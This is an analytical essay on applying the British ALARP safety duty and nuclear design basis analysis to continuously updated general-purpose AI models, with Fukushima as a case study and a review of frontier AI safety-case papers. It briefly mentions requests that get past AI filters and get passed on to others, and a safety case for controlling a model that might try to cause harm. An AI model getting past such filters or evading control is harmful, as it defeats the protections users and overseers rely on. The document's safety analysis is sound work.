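# Fixed design basis assumptions and continuously updated general-purpose AI models

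## ALARP, safety cases and how general-purpose AI models are supplied

British safety law requires those who create a risk to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty is known as ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It developed around mines, factories and, later, nuclear reactors, which change slowly and mostly because their operators change them. An operator can describe such a plant, state its purpose and list its possible faults. The argument that the plant is safe enough depends on that description.

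The safety argument for a general-purpose AI model has less to support it. The same model can write software and summarise medical notes, and its developer supplies it without one defined use. The developer also keeps changing the model after release, while customers train it further on their own data and connect it to software that changes too. Whether anyone can show that the model's risks are ALARP depends partly on how the duty works and partly on what customers receive when they buy access.

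### The duty and the gross disproportion test

The leading case began when a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed onto a Mr Edwards and killed him as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the mine's owner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains, the owner could avoid civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of workplace safety cases, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

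In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner succeeds only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which must be insignificant by comparison. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. The owner also bears the burden of proof, so a gap in the evidence counts against the person who created the risk.

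Parliament later included the same idea in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Section 3(1) extends protection to non-employees whom the employer's undertaking may affect. ALARP is the working name for the same test as SFAIRP.

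The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects British nuclear sites, has written some of the fullest guidance on applying that test. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025, sums up the test in two questions for the dutyholder, the person or organisation on whom the law places the duty: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? Showing that it has met a safety target is not a sufficient answer. The dutyholder must look for further measures, starting with the safest option, and give a reason for each one it declines.

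When ONR judges whether a measure is reasonably practicable, it does not consider whether the dutyholder can afford it, and it holds small firms to the same standard as large ones. Cost-benefit analysis may support an ALARP argument but cannot be the whole argument. No authority has fixed the ratio at which a measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit (the later discussion of cost covers the suggested multipliers). The duty covers only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within the dutyholder's control or influence. A foreseeable possibility of harm is enough, even if nobody has been harmed.

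Lawyers disagree about the word "gross". In *Baker v Quantum*, a factory noise claim that reached the Supreme Court in 2011, one judgment called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. *Factory fit*, the Solicitors Journal report of the case, also says the disproportion "need not be gross", though it records that all the justices put the burden of proof on the employer. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation took up the criticism and recommended a plain test of proportionality.

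Ministers instead undertook, in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with any changes to be final before the end of 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions, another part of the programme, were over 90 days late. ONR's guidance still uses the gross disproportion test. A change would alter how much weight employers must give to safety, but they would still have to make the comparison themselves.

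### Relevant good practice

Most employers never weigh risks from first principles, because other people have already worked out how to control familiar hazards, such as an unguarded blade or an open roof edge. Regulators use the term "relevant good practice" for accepted controls that normally reduce the risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, which may fall short of the best practice achieved. "Relevant" means that the practice applies to the circumstances in hand.

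ONR ranks sources of relevant good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice come first because statute gives them a special status, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written sources such as national and industry standards, and finally an industry's well-established but unwritten practices. None of these sources is itself law. A dutyholder may take another approach if it can show that this also satisfies the duty, but ONR does not usually accept a lower standard of protection than current good practice provides. ONR announced a policy on this in September 2026, in a notice that appears beneath Wangmo's article. The policy repeats that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and allows inspectors to draw on sectors beyond nuclear.

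The method is much less useful for novel technology, because there are few similar circumstances to draw on. In such cases ONR treats whatever good practice exists as a starting point and expects a more detailed demonstration, with a wider and better documented search for options. General-purpose AI is in roughly this position. Developers commonly test models for dangerous abilities before release and put filters around them afterwards, and these practices are arguably becoming established in the industry. However common a practice is, someone still has to judge that a developer who follows it has reduced the risk to ALARP, and no British regulator has made that judgement for general-purpose models.

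### Whether a risk is tolerable

Whether a risk is ALARP is a separate question from whether society should tolerate it at all. For the second question, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, developed a framework that sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. ONR uses this framework to decide where to direct its attention. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) gives the boundaries. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for a worker, as is one above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. The draft was open for consultation until 18 September, and the final version is due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new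 safety rules* (2026).

The legal duty does not depend on these bands. A dutyholder that has taken every reasonably practicable measure has met the ALARP duty, even if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it can expect close attention from the regulator and perhaps pressure to shut down. Conversely, a dutyholder is in breach of the law if it leaves out a cheap measure that would reduce a risk further, even if the risk is already so small that ONR would spend no time on it.

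This separation is useful for AI. The framework's figures came from industrial experience, and no comparable record exists for general-purpose models, so a developer would struggle to say which band a model belongs in. The developer could still ask what more it might do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do it. It would need some estimate of the risk to compare with the cost of a measure, but a rough estimate can be enough when the measure is cheap and the possible harm is serious.

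### Safety cases and their owners

High-hazard industries record the argument in a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. It consists of claims, arguments that support them, and evidence for those arguments. For example, an operator might claim that cooling will continue if a pump fails, argue that a second pump on a separate power supply starts automatically, and provide that pump's test records as evidence.

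Much of the work in preparing a safety case is describing the plant. ONR expects the case to reflect the real facility, its processes and materials, and to analyse systematically the significant faults, their likelihoods and their consequences. The limits within which staff must operate the plant come from that analysis. The case should also state its uncertainties and weak points. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wanted writing a safety case to make people look hard for ways to lower the risk. This has not always happened in practice, and the UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed and serve mainly to satisfy the regulator.

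The ALARP duty applies to every employer in Great Britain, but not all of them have to produce a safety case. A site licence condition requires the operator of a nuclear installation to produce an adequate one, and ONR expects it to show that risks are ALARP. An ordinary employer with five or more staff has to record the significant findings of its risk assessment, which is a much lighter task.

The dutyholder owns the safety case, even where consultants write it, because those who create risks are responsible for managing them. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* places this principle at the root of British safety law. On a nuclear site the dutyholder is easy to identify because it is the company that holds the licence, and it cannot delegate its prime responsibility to a designer or contractor. Where two sites are next to each other,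 ONR asks each operator for its own ALARP justification. An operator may not use costs that would fall on its neighbour as grounds for refusing a measure, and the two may combine their calculations only if they belong to the same legal entity. That rule would matter a good deal for AI, where several companies are usually involved between the training of a model and its use.

### How a general-purpose model reaches its users

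Suppose a chemical company buys an assistant that answers its fitters' questions about pump maintenance. The software firm that sells the assistant built it on a large AI company's model. The AI company is usually called the developer, and the software firm the deployer.

The developer begins with pretraining, which runs a neural network over vast amounts of text, code and often images, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts well what comes next. The resulting model has broad abilities and is not specialized for any particular task. The developer then trains the same weights further, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. The model's tendency to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests comes largely from this stage.

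When the model is in service, two more layers surround the weights, system instructions and filters. System instructions are text that the service places before the user's input. The software firm might tell the assistant to answer only from the manufacturers' manuals and to remind fitters to isolate a pump before opening it. Rewriting these instructions takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model, but it can change the answers a great deal. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests and answers and block some of them.

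Customers can use a general-purpose AI model through a hosted service or, if the developer publishes the weights, download it. A hosted model runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can correct a fault for all customers at once, but it can also change the model when some customers would prefer to keep the existing version. A downloaded copy stays the same until its holder changes it, but the developer cannot recall it or make the holder run any filters.

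The customer may also fine-tune the model or build a scaffold around it. Fine-tuning is further training on the customer's data, which the software firm might do with several years of maintenance records. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools, memory and means to act. In the pump assistant, the scaffold searches the manuals and passes the relevant pages to the model. If the firm also lets the assistant raise work orders, a wrong answer can become an instruction on a worker's job sheet.

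The table sets out who controls each layer. The rates of change are rough, and vary between suppliers.

| Layer | Who controls it | How often it changes | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Developer | Every few months to a year | The base networks behind GPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Further training | Developer | Every few weeks to months | Updated releases within those families |
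| System instructions | Developer in its own apps, deployer in products built on the model | At any time | The standing instructions in ChatGPT |
| Filters | Whoever runs the model, usually the developer for a hosted service | At any time, often after misuse | The misuse classifiers around Claude |
| Fine-tuning | Customer or deployer | Whenever it retrains | A company's own version of a DeepSeek model |
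| Scaffold | Deployer, or the developer where it sells a finished agent | Every few days to weeks | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot |

Some developers let customers stay on a dated version, which keeps the weights fixed for a while, but not necessarily the filters around them. Even then, no one in the pump example controls the whole system. The developer knows the most about the weights but may never learn that the model is being used for advice on pumps. The chemical company knows its pumps and fitters, but beyond choosing the product and setting rules for its use, it may have no control over any layer in the table.

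### Whether the duty binds AI developers

ALARP is a British legal concept. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar principle, that protection should provide the highest level of safety that can reasonably be achieved, but the Edwards balancing test, with the burden of proof on the employer, comes from British law.

The general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* make no exception for AI. The chemical company is an employer, so if a wrong answer from the assistant could injure a fitter, the company must already reduce that risk so far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer with staff in Britain owes them the same duty. Its undertaking may also affect other people, and on a broad reading section 3(1) could cover some of the physical harm its models cause.

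That reading has limits. The Act protects health and safety, which leaves out fraud and most breaches of privacy. Many developers train and run their models abroad. A developer could also dispute whether it could foresee or control what a distant customer did with its model, and the courts have not settled the point. (Section 6 of the Act, on those who supply articles for use at work, raises separate difficulties.)

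British law does not require a developer to produce a safety case for a general-purpose model, and there is no equivalent of the nuclear site licence that would impose this requirement. ONR's advice on AI in *Safety cases* concerns operators who use AI to draft or analyse their own cases. ONR says they should disclose this and check the output. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing the ALARP guidelines for its inspectors, which date from 2001, before general-purpose models existed. Asking for an ALARP demonstration that covers the model itself, across all its uses, is therefore a proposal by analogy with the nuclear industry. A developer could prepare one voluntarily, but no British regulator is responsible for accepting or rejecting it.

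## What a design basis fixes

An ALARP argument for a nuclear plant needs a stated set of things that could go wrong, which engineers call the design basis. *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), an ONR guide for its inspectors, uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) definition: "the range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account in the design". Designers choose these conditions and events by established criteria, and the plant must withstand all of them without exceeding its authorised limits.

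For a reactor on the coast, the design basis might include a burst cooling pipe, a fire in a cable room, the loss of the grid connection and a flood of a stated height. It covers only the events it explicitly lists. A plant may survive an unlisted event, but its operator cannot rely on that in the safety case because no one has shown that the plant would survive.

### How the analysis works

Design basis analysis is deterministic. The analyst assumes that a particular fault has happened and checks, under strict rules, whether the plant can withstand it, rather than calculating the overall likelihood of an accident. Pessimistic assumptions compensate for what the analyst does not know.

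The operator first lists the initiating faults, which are the equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could each start an accident. Under ONR's guide, a fault counts if, with nothing to stop it, it could give a worker a radiation dose of 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) or someone outside the site 0.01 mSv. Teams find faults by walking round the plant, studying past incidents and working systematically through the ways each component could fail. They have to cover more than normal running, because during maintenance and refuelling crews deliberately bypass barriers and people work in unusual places. They also have to consider the loss of shared services such as electricity, water and compressed air.

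The operator may then drop from the list any plant fault that starts less often than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards the cut-off is once in 10,000 years, because the records are too short to support estimates of rarer events. The operator must estimate the severity of the 10,000-year event conservatively. The 2026 draft of ONR's safety assessment principles would let operators set the cut-off for natural hazards anywhere between those two frequencies. An operator may also exclude a failure if it has a strong, specific argument that the failure will be prevented. The standard example is the gross failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, against which no practicable protection exists.

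Some faults drop out because their consequences are too small. The rarer the fault, the larger the dose it may cause before ONR expects a design basis analysis. The draft principles give these thresholds, which apply to the dose before any active safety measure has worked:

| How often the fault starts | Dose to a person on site | Dose to a person off site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
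| Once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

Inspectors use all these values as guides, not rigid limits. An operator may set its own values, but it may not split one fault into several rarer ones to get below a threshold. It must still use other methods to show that the risks from the excluded faults are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

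For each fault that remains, the analyst works out how events would unfold and which safety measures would bring the plant to a stable, safe state. Suppose that a reactor loses its grid connection about once in a hundred years, and that a set of diesel generators then starts up to power the cooling pumps. Similar generators can all fail for the same reason. ONR accepts no claim that such a shared failure is rarer than once in 100,000 demands, and it considers even once in 10,000 hard to support. Taking the latter figure, the frequency of losing the grid and every generator together is:

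10⁻² per year × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per year

If a plant loses grid power once in 100 years and its backup generators fail once in every 10,000 demands, it will lose both about once in a million years, or 10⁻⁶ per year. This is above ONR's typical cut-off of 10⁻⁷ per year for a sequence of failures at a high-hazard plant, so the sequence stays inside the design basis and the operator must show that a second, different means of cooling would work. If the grid failed only once in 10,000 years, the result would be 10⁻⁸ per year and one well-engineered set of generators would be enough. Operators usually simplify this into a rule that any fault that starts more than once in 1,000 years needs two different kinds of protection. ONR expects more modest reliability claims for complex or novel systems, such as equipment actuated by software.

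The analyst must also assume that the fault begins in the worst operating state the plant's rules permit, with the worst permitted combination of equipment out for maintenance, and that one further component fails at random. Ordinary equipment that might have helped is assumed to do nothing. Analysts commonly assume that staff take no useful action in the control room for the first 30 minutes, or elsewhere on the plant for the first 60. Even then, at least one barrier should keep the radioactive material in, and nobody should receive a significant dose. The analysis should also show no cliff edge, meaning that no small change in an assumption makes the outcome dramatically worse.

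Finally, the operator turns the results into requirements. A table called the fault schedule links each fault to the measures that protect against it. The analysis determines the flow a pump must deliver, the temperature at which the reactor must trip, the number of generators that must be available and sometimes the minimum number of staff. These limits become the plant's operating rules.

### What the ALARP argument takes from it

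Design basis analysis gives the operator much of the information needed to assess risk in the ALARP comparison: the faults, the harm each could do if nothing stopped it, the measures that stop that harm, and the margin by which they succeed. It also exposes shortfalls. If an older plant does not meet a modern rule, the operator must either improve the plant or justify the gap with an ALARP argument. Engineers can also use the analysis at the design stage to compare options, such as a larger pump or a second pump of a different type.

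The pessimism that makes the analysis robust can distort that comparison. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), from the Safety Case Forum, a group of British nuclear operators, gives the example of a fault with a best-estimate dose of 15 mSv and a conservative dose of 60 mSv. Conservatisms also multiply, so if an analyst sets each of three inputs ten times too high, the calculated dose is a thousand times too high. The operator may then order extra inspections to guard against an exaggerated accident. Maintenance workers receive real doses every year from carrying out these inspections, so the total risk could go up. ONR accepts this point and treats the robustness of the design basis analysis as only one part of its judgement on whether risks are ALARP.

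### What lies outside the design basis

A plant's design basis is different from its intended use. A power reactor is intended to generate electricity, but its design basis has to include faults such as a loss of cooling. The intended use still affects which faults are included. For instance, ONR expects the operator to review the list of faults when a station stops generating and starts removing its fuel.

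The safe operating envelope is the range of pressures, temperatures and equipment states within which staff keep the plant during normal operation. The design basis covers the faults that might start within that range. The analyst assumes each fault starts from the worst point inside the envelope, so the analysis no longer covers a plant that moves outside it, even if nothing has failed yet.

Operators use two other methods to study accidents that are too rare or too severe for the design basis. In probabilistic safety analysis, they estimate the likelihood of many combinations of failures and add up the resulting risk, using realistic figures where they can. In severe accident analysis, they assume the plant is already badly damaged and work out what could still prevent or limit a release.

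These analyses support defence in depth, which gives a plant five levels of protection that are as independent of one another as possible. Sound design and operation prevent faults, and control systems and alarms catch departures from normal running. If those fail, safety systems deal with the faults in the design basis. The fourth level is severe accident measures, and the fifth is the emergency response on and off the site. British operators use design basis analysis mainly to test the second and third levels, the control systems and the safety systems.

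A good deal of risk can remain beyond the design basis. *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles* (Thompson, Allmark and colleagues, 2015) reports simplified calculations for plants designed to withstand a once-in-10,000-years earthquake. Most of the earthquake risk came from stronger shocks, those expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. The calculations were indicative and did not describe any particular plant. The paper, written by ONR inspectors, nevertheless concludes that design basis analysis cannot by itself guarantee that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It describes the chosen hazard level as a man-made criterion to help designers, with no safety value of its own.

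### Fukushima Daiichi

The March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan was an unusually direct test of the design basis concept, because the plant was much as its operator, TEPCO, had described it, but the tsunami was higher than the design had assumed.

According to the IAEA's report on the accident, the original design allowed for a tsunami 3.1 metres above sea level, the height observed at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The designers had no records of large tsunamis starting close to the site, and they took this absence as support for the low figure. The seawalls could hold back a tsunami of 5.5 metres. In 2009, TEPCO raised its estimate to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors in response.

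Sources differ on the official figure. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* uses Japanese government data and gives 5.7 metres as the level in the plant's permit, but that figure seems to come from a reassessment after 2002 that did not alter the licensing documents. Whichever figure is correct, it was far below the largest wave, which reached 14 to 15 metres. The ground around the four worst-placed reactors stood at only 10 metres.

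The earthquake came first, and the plant withstood it. Three of the six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. The site lost its grid connection, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. At a few points the shaking exceeded the design values by up to a quarter, but the engineers had left enough margin, and the IAEA found no sign of damage to the main safety features from the shaking.

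They had left no such margin for flooding. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the largest wave flooded the buildings, and only one of the 13 diesel generators kept working. The reactors had batteries meant to last eight hours without mains or generator power, but in three units the flood disabled the battery supply too, within about 15 minutes. Operators there had no procedure for losing both. A single cause had defeated the first three levels of defence in depth at once, and equipment intended for the fourth was unavailable when staff needed it. Three reactor cores suffered severe damage.

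A tsunami of about 13 metres hit Onagawa, another nuclear plant on the same coast. Its design basis was 13.6 metres, and its main buildings stood slightly higher.

TEPCO already had a better estimate from a trial calculation it ran between 2007 and 2009, which assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast and produced a wave of around 15 metres. TEPCO and the Japanese regulator decided that more study was needed, and neither put interim protection in place. The British ALARP duty did not apply in Japan, but its questions would have been useful. TEPCO could have put key electrical equipment in watertight rooms or on higher ground. Under ALARP, it would have had to justify not doing so, and an unfinished study would have been a weak reason when the possible harm was so great.

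Britain's Chief Nuclear Inspector reviewed the lessons of Fukushima in 2011 and found no significant gaps in ONR's existing principles, but ONR still revised them in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). Thompson and colleagues explain that the new edition added a principle on analysis beyond the design basis. Operators should now find the hazard level at which safety functions would fail, and confirm that there is no "cliff edge", where a hazard slightly above the design level would have much worse consequences. ONR also added a principle on how to screen hazards and expanded its guidance on flooding. It expects safety equipment to be above the design flood level, and operators to check any flood defences that belong to someone else.

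The 2026 draft goes further for hazards that change over time. ONR would expect operators to periodically confirm the design basis for these hazards, redefine it where necessary, and identify in advance the points at which they will need extra protection. Climate change is the obvious reason. A safety case can therefore fail because the plant has changed, or because an assumption about the world outside it was wrong or has become outdated. Freezing an AI model's weights would prevent changes to the model but would not correct wrong or outdated assumptions about the world outside it.

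### The things held fixed

A design basis fixes the range within which a system may vary. A reactor's safety case, for example, remains valid through startup, shutdown and maintenance because the operator has stated the permitted range in advance and the analyst has examined the worst point in it.

Five things need a range of this kind. No regulator has specified their equivalents for a general-purpose AI model, but the layers described earlier suggest the following.

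| Fixed item | At a nuclear plant | For a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The installed equipment, its condition and settings, and which items may be out of service together | The exact weights, system instructions, filters, fine-tuning and scaffold, and which filters may be offline while the model runs |
| Operating modes | Full power, shutdown, refuelling and maintenance | Answering questions, using tools or working unattended, each with stated permissions |
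| Environment | Earthquakes, floods, the grid supply and neighbouring plants | The documents, software, other AI systems and people that supply the model's inputs |
| Use | Generating electricity or, later, removing fuel | The permitted tasks and users, such as pump advice for trained fitters |
| Operator | A licensed company with trained staff who have a stated time in which to act | The developer, the deployer and the user, including whoever checks an answer before acting on it |

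The comparison is weakest for the environment. A cut-off such as once in 10,000 years makes sense for floods, because the sea does not react to the height of the wall. Nuclear operators assess deliberate attacks under separate security law. For a general-purpose model, misuse is one of the main dangers, and a person who finds a request that gets past the filters can repeat it straight away and pass it on to others. The rarity of such a request in earlier records would therefore be a poor guide to how often it will occur next. A developer might do better to assume that the attack occurs and show what limits the harm, much as a nuclear analyst assumes that the grid has failed.

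The operator is difficult for a different reason, which is that the developer has no authority over that person. A nuclear analyst can allow control room staff 30 minutes because one company trains them, writes their instructions and decides how many are on shift. In the pump example, the fitter has the last chance to catch a wrong answer. The chemical company can train the fitter and require a second check before anyone opens a pump. The developer can do neither, so it could count on either check only if the deployer and the chemical company had agreed to provide it.

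## The argument that a changing model cannot be shown to be ALARP

A safety argument of the nuclear kind needs stated limits on what a system is, how it runs and what people use it for. General-purpose AI models seem to have no such limits, which suggests a short argument against ever showing that their risks are ALARP:

1. An ALARP demonstration shows, for the foreseeable risks of a specified system, that no further measure is reasonably practicable.
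2. Specifying a system requires a fixed configuration, fixed operating modes and a stated use.
3. General-purpose models have none of these.
4. Therefore nobody can make an ALARP demonstration for a general-purpose model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject one of them.

The first premise closely follows nuclear guidance. ONR tells its inspectors to check that an operator has considered every foreseeable risk under its control, in all permitted operating states. According to ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a safety case should also be complete for its intended purpose and show how the operator will keep risks ALARP for as long as the case is valid.

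The second premise is stricter than the guidance, because a permitted state need not be fixed. The third is also overstated, because a hosted model has an exact configuration at any given moment and developers commonly forbid some uses. But the configuration may be different next month, and there are far too many remaining uses to analyse one by one.

### Who argues something close to this

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form. The closest is Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits. Its main idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that most audits of AI systems test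 general properties without stating any such domain, and that for general-purpose models this makes evaluating risk "intractable due to the sheer number of applications".

Khlaaf proposes assessing one application at a time. The assessor describes the application, the people involved, the points where the system takes in data or acts on the world, the groups it might harm and the assets it might expose, and then looks for hazards within that description. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. They have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle, and Khlaaf thinks insisting on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task would be just as unproductive.

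The same paper gives a reason to doubt that freezing a model would be enough. Hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of design mistakes. A machine learning model's design determines only how it learns, not what it will learn. An engineer can calculate a pipe's bursting pressure from its dimensions and material, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights in the same way. Even so, Khlaaf does not rule out applying the British test to AI. The paper's stated aim is to build confidence that a system has addressed its risks "so far as is reasonably practicable".

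Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions make no sense without specifying the context in which the model will be used. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

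This is a good argument against relying on the model alone, but an ALARP demonstration does not have to do that. A developer could list "refuse all emails" as a possible measure, reject it because the sacrifice would be enormous, and consider the next option. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest looking back over an account's requests for signs of abuse. They expect this to be much easier than judging each request alone, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine.

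*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply published that May, also accepts that many safety measures belong outside the model, but argues that some belong inside it. ONR's order of preference, which ranks eliminating a hazard above controlling it, gives this some support. For some dangerous knowledge, the nearest equivalent to elimination is leaving the material out of the training data.

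*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes a blunter version of the second premise. Manufacturers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and length of service, so a tester can find that it fails to meet that rating. Language models have no comparable specification, so the post argues that verifying their safety is meaningless, and that a model released without a clear statement of its safe uses is unsafe. One commenter objected that a rod is just as strong without a standard, even though it would be foolish to build it into a car. This distinction between being safe and being known to be safe matters a good deal for ALARP.

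Two papers from researchers at the University of York, a centre for work on safety cases, object to how AI specialists have used the method. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for examining what a model can do "in isolation of a specific deployment environment". It starts from a British defence standard, which defines a safety case as an argument about a specific application in a specific operating environment. The paper's scheme still includes a general argument, in a module for a general-purpose model supported by capability tests, independent audits and attempts to break the model's safeguards. That module feeds into a larger argument about the system that uses the model, and another about the ethical trade-offs.

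*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the timing of frontier safety cases. Most argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. The paper compares this with aerospace, where manufacturers test engines by firing birds at them but also rely on the decisions their engineers made throughout the design. It calls for a safety case that begins before training and continues until the developer retires the model. On this view, changes to the model are a reason to keep revising the safety case, and the paper never suggests that they make one impossible.

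Feakins and colleagues also treat ALARP as usable for frontier models. They sketch how a developer might address the risk that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. Because refusals are imperfect, it then trains the model to reason about written safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept what remains. These steps resemble an ordinary ALARP argument, and they apply to the model whatever product uses it.

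They are less convincing on extinction. They write that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they offer ALARP as a way to avoid this problem. But if the harm were infinite, no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to any reduction in its probability, so the developer would have to adopt every measure that helped at all, including not releasing the model. The test gives a more useful answer only if someone assigns the harm a finite value.

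### The reply from supporters of frontier safety cases

The main reply is *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper agrees that a safety case must state its operational context, but denies that the context has to be a single use. For a frontier model, it can be a widespread release in which many people use the system for whatever they like. The case then specifies who can access the model, how, and under which safeguards.

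Their answer to the problem of change is to write the permitted changes into the scope. The developer states which changes to the model or its release the case already covers and which would require a new one. It also states how long the case is valid, what it assumes and which uses it excludes, such as medical diagnosis. Their illustration is a model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The developer tests its dangerous capabilities and leaves a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, with another for further training. Once the model has used up these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. (How to set such a range is the problem of approving changes in advance.)

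The model still has an enormous number of uses, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can assess every possible scenario individually. They suggest that early safety cases would instead rely on an "inability argument", which replaces a very long list of claims about how people might use the model with one claim about what it can do. If testers try hard to make a model carry out a serious cyberattack and fail, then no customer should be able to do it either, whatever product the customer has built.

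The method is a clever way to avoid the second premise, but it has two weaknesses. First, an inability argument works only while the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2024. Buhl and colleagues expected that models would eventually gain dangerous capabilities and that developers would then have to show that their safeguards worked, but there was no established method for doing so. They thought safety cases might have to be limited to specific applications, which is close to Khlaaf's position. Second, an inability argument does not cover ordinary mistakes. For example, a model that cannot attack a power station can still tell a fitter to open a pressurised pump.

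The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that its researchers have since drafted an inability argument for cyberattacks and sketched a safety case for controlling a model that might try to cause harm. The institute has also moved some way towards its critics' position. Habli and colleagues quote a report in which it calls for arguments about "more than just the technical system".

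Even a successful case of this type would be only part of an ALARP demonstration. In their example, Buhl and colleagues set the objective of keeping the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million. Meeting that target would not on its own satisfy the ALARP duty, because the developer would still have to justify not adopting the risk-reduction measures it had declined.

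### Three possible conclusions

Someone who accepts all three premises might conclude that the ALARP duty does not apply to a changing model, that a developer cannot meet the duty, or that a developer cannot demonstrate having met it. These are different claims, and the premises are only about demonstration.

Whether the duty applies depends on the wording of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 3 covers how an employer conducts its "undertaking". It does not mention a design basis, a list of faults or a stated purpose, and many undertakings have none of these. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) concerns a nursing home, where residents, staff and routines change all the time. A resident died after scalding water entered her bath. The prosecution mainly argued that the home should have fitted and maintained suitable temperature-control valves and trained its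 staff properly, which could be understood without a complete specification of the home. Frequent updates are therefore not grounds for saying that the Act does not apply to an AI developer, though the developer may have other grounds.

The duty is also continuous. ONR notes that a change in circumstances can alter both a risk and the adequacy of the measures against it, and it expects dutyholders to reduce risks further whenever this is reasonably practicable. A developer that updates its model monthly therefore has to reassess each month whether the risks are ALARP.

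The premises also do not show that a developer cannot meet the duty. The duty covers only what is reasonably practicable, so by definition it never requires the impossible. A developer could meet it without being able to prove that it had, just as the unrated rod may be strong.

Another problem with the argument is that much of the model's constant change is avoidable, because the developer chooses it. A developer could update less often, test each update for longer, or keep a model out of certain kinds of work. These are safety measures, so the gross disproportion test applies to them as it does to any other. If a developer says that its model changes too fast for anyone to assess the risks, a regulator could fairly ask why the developer does not change it more slowly.

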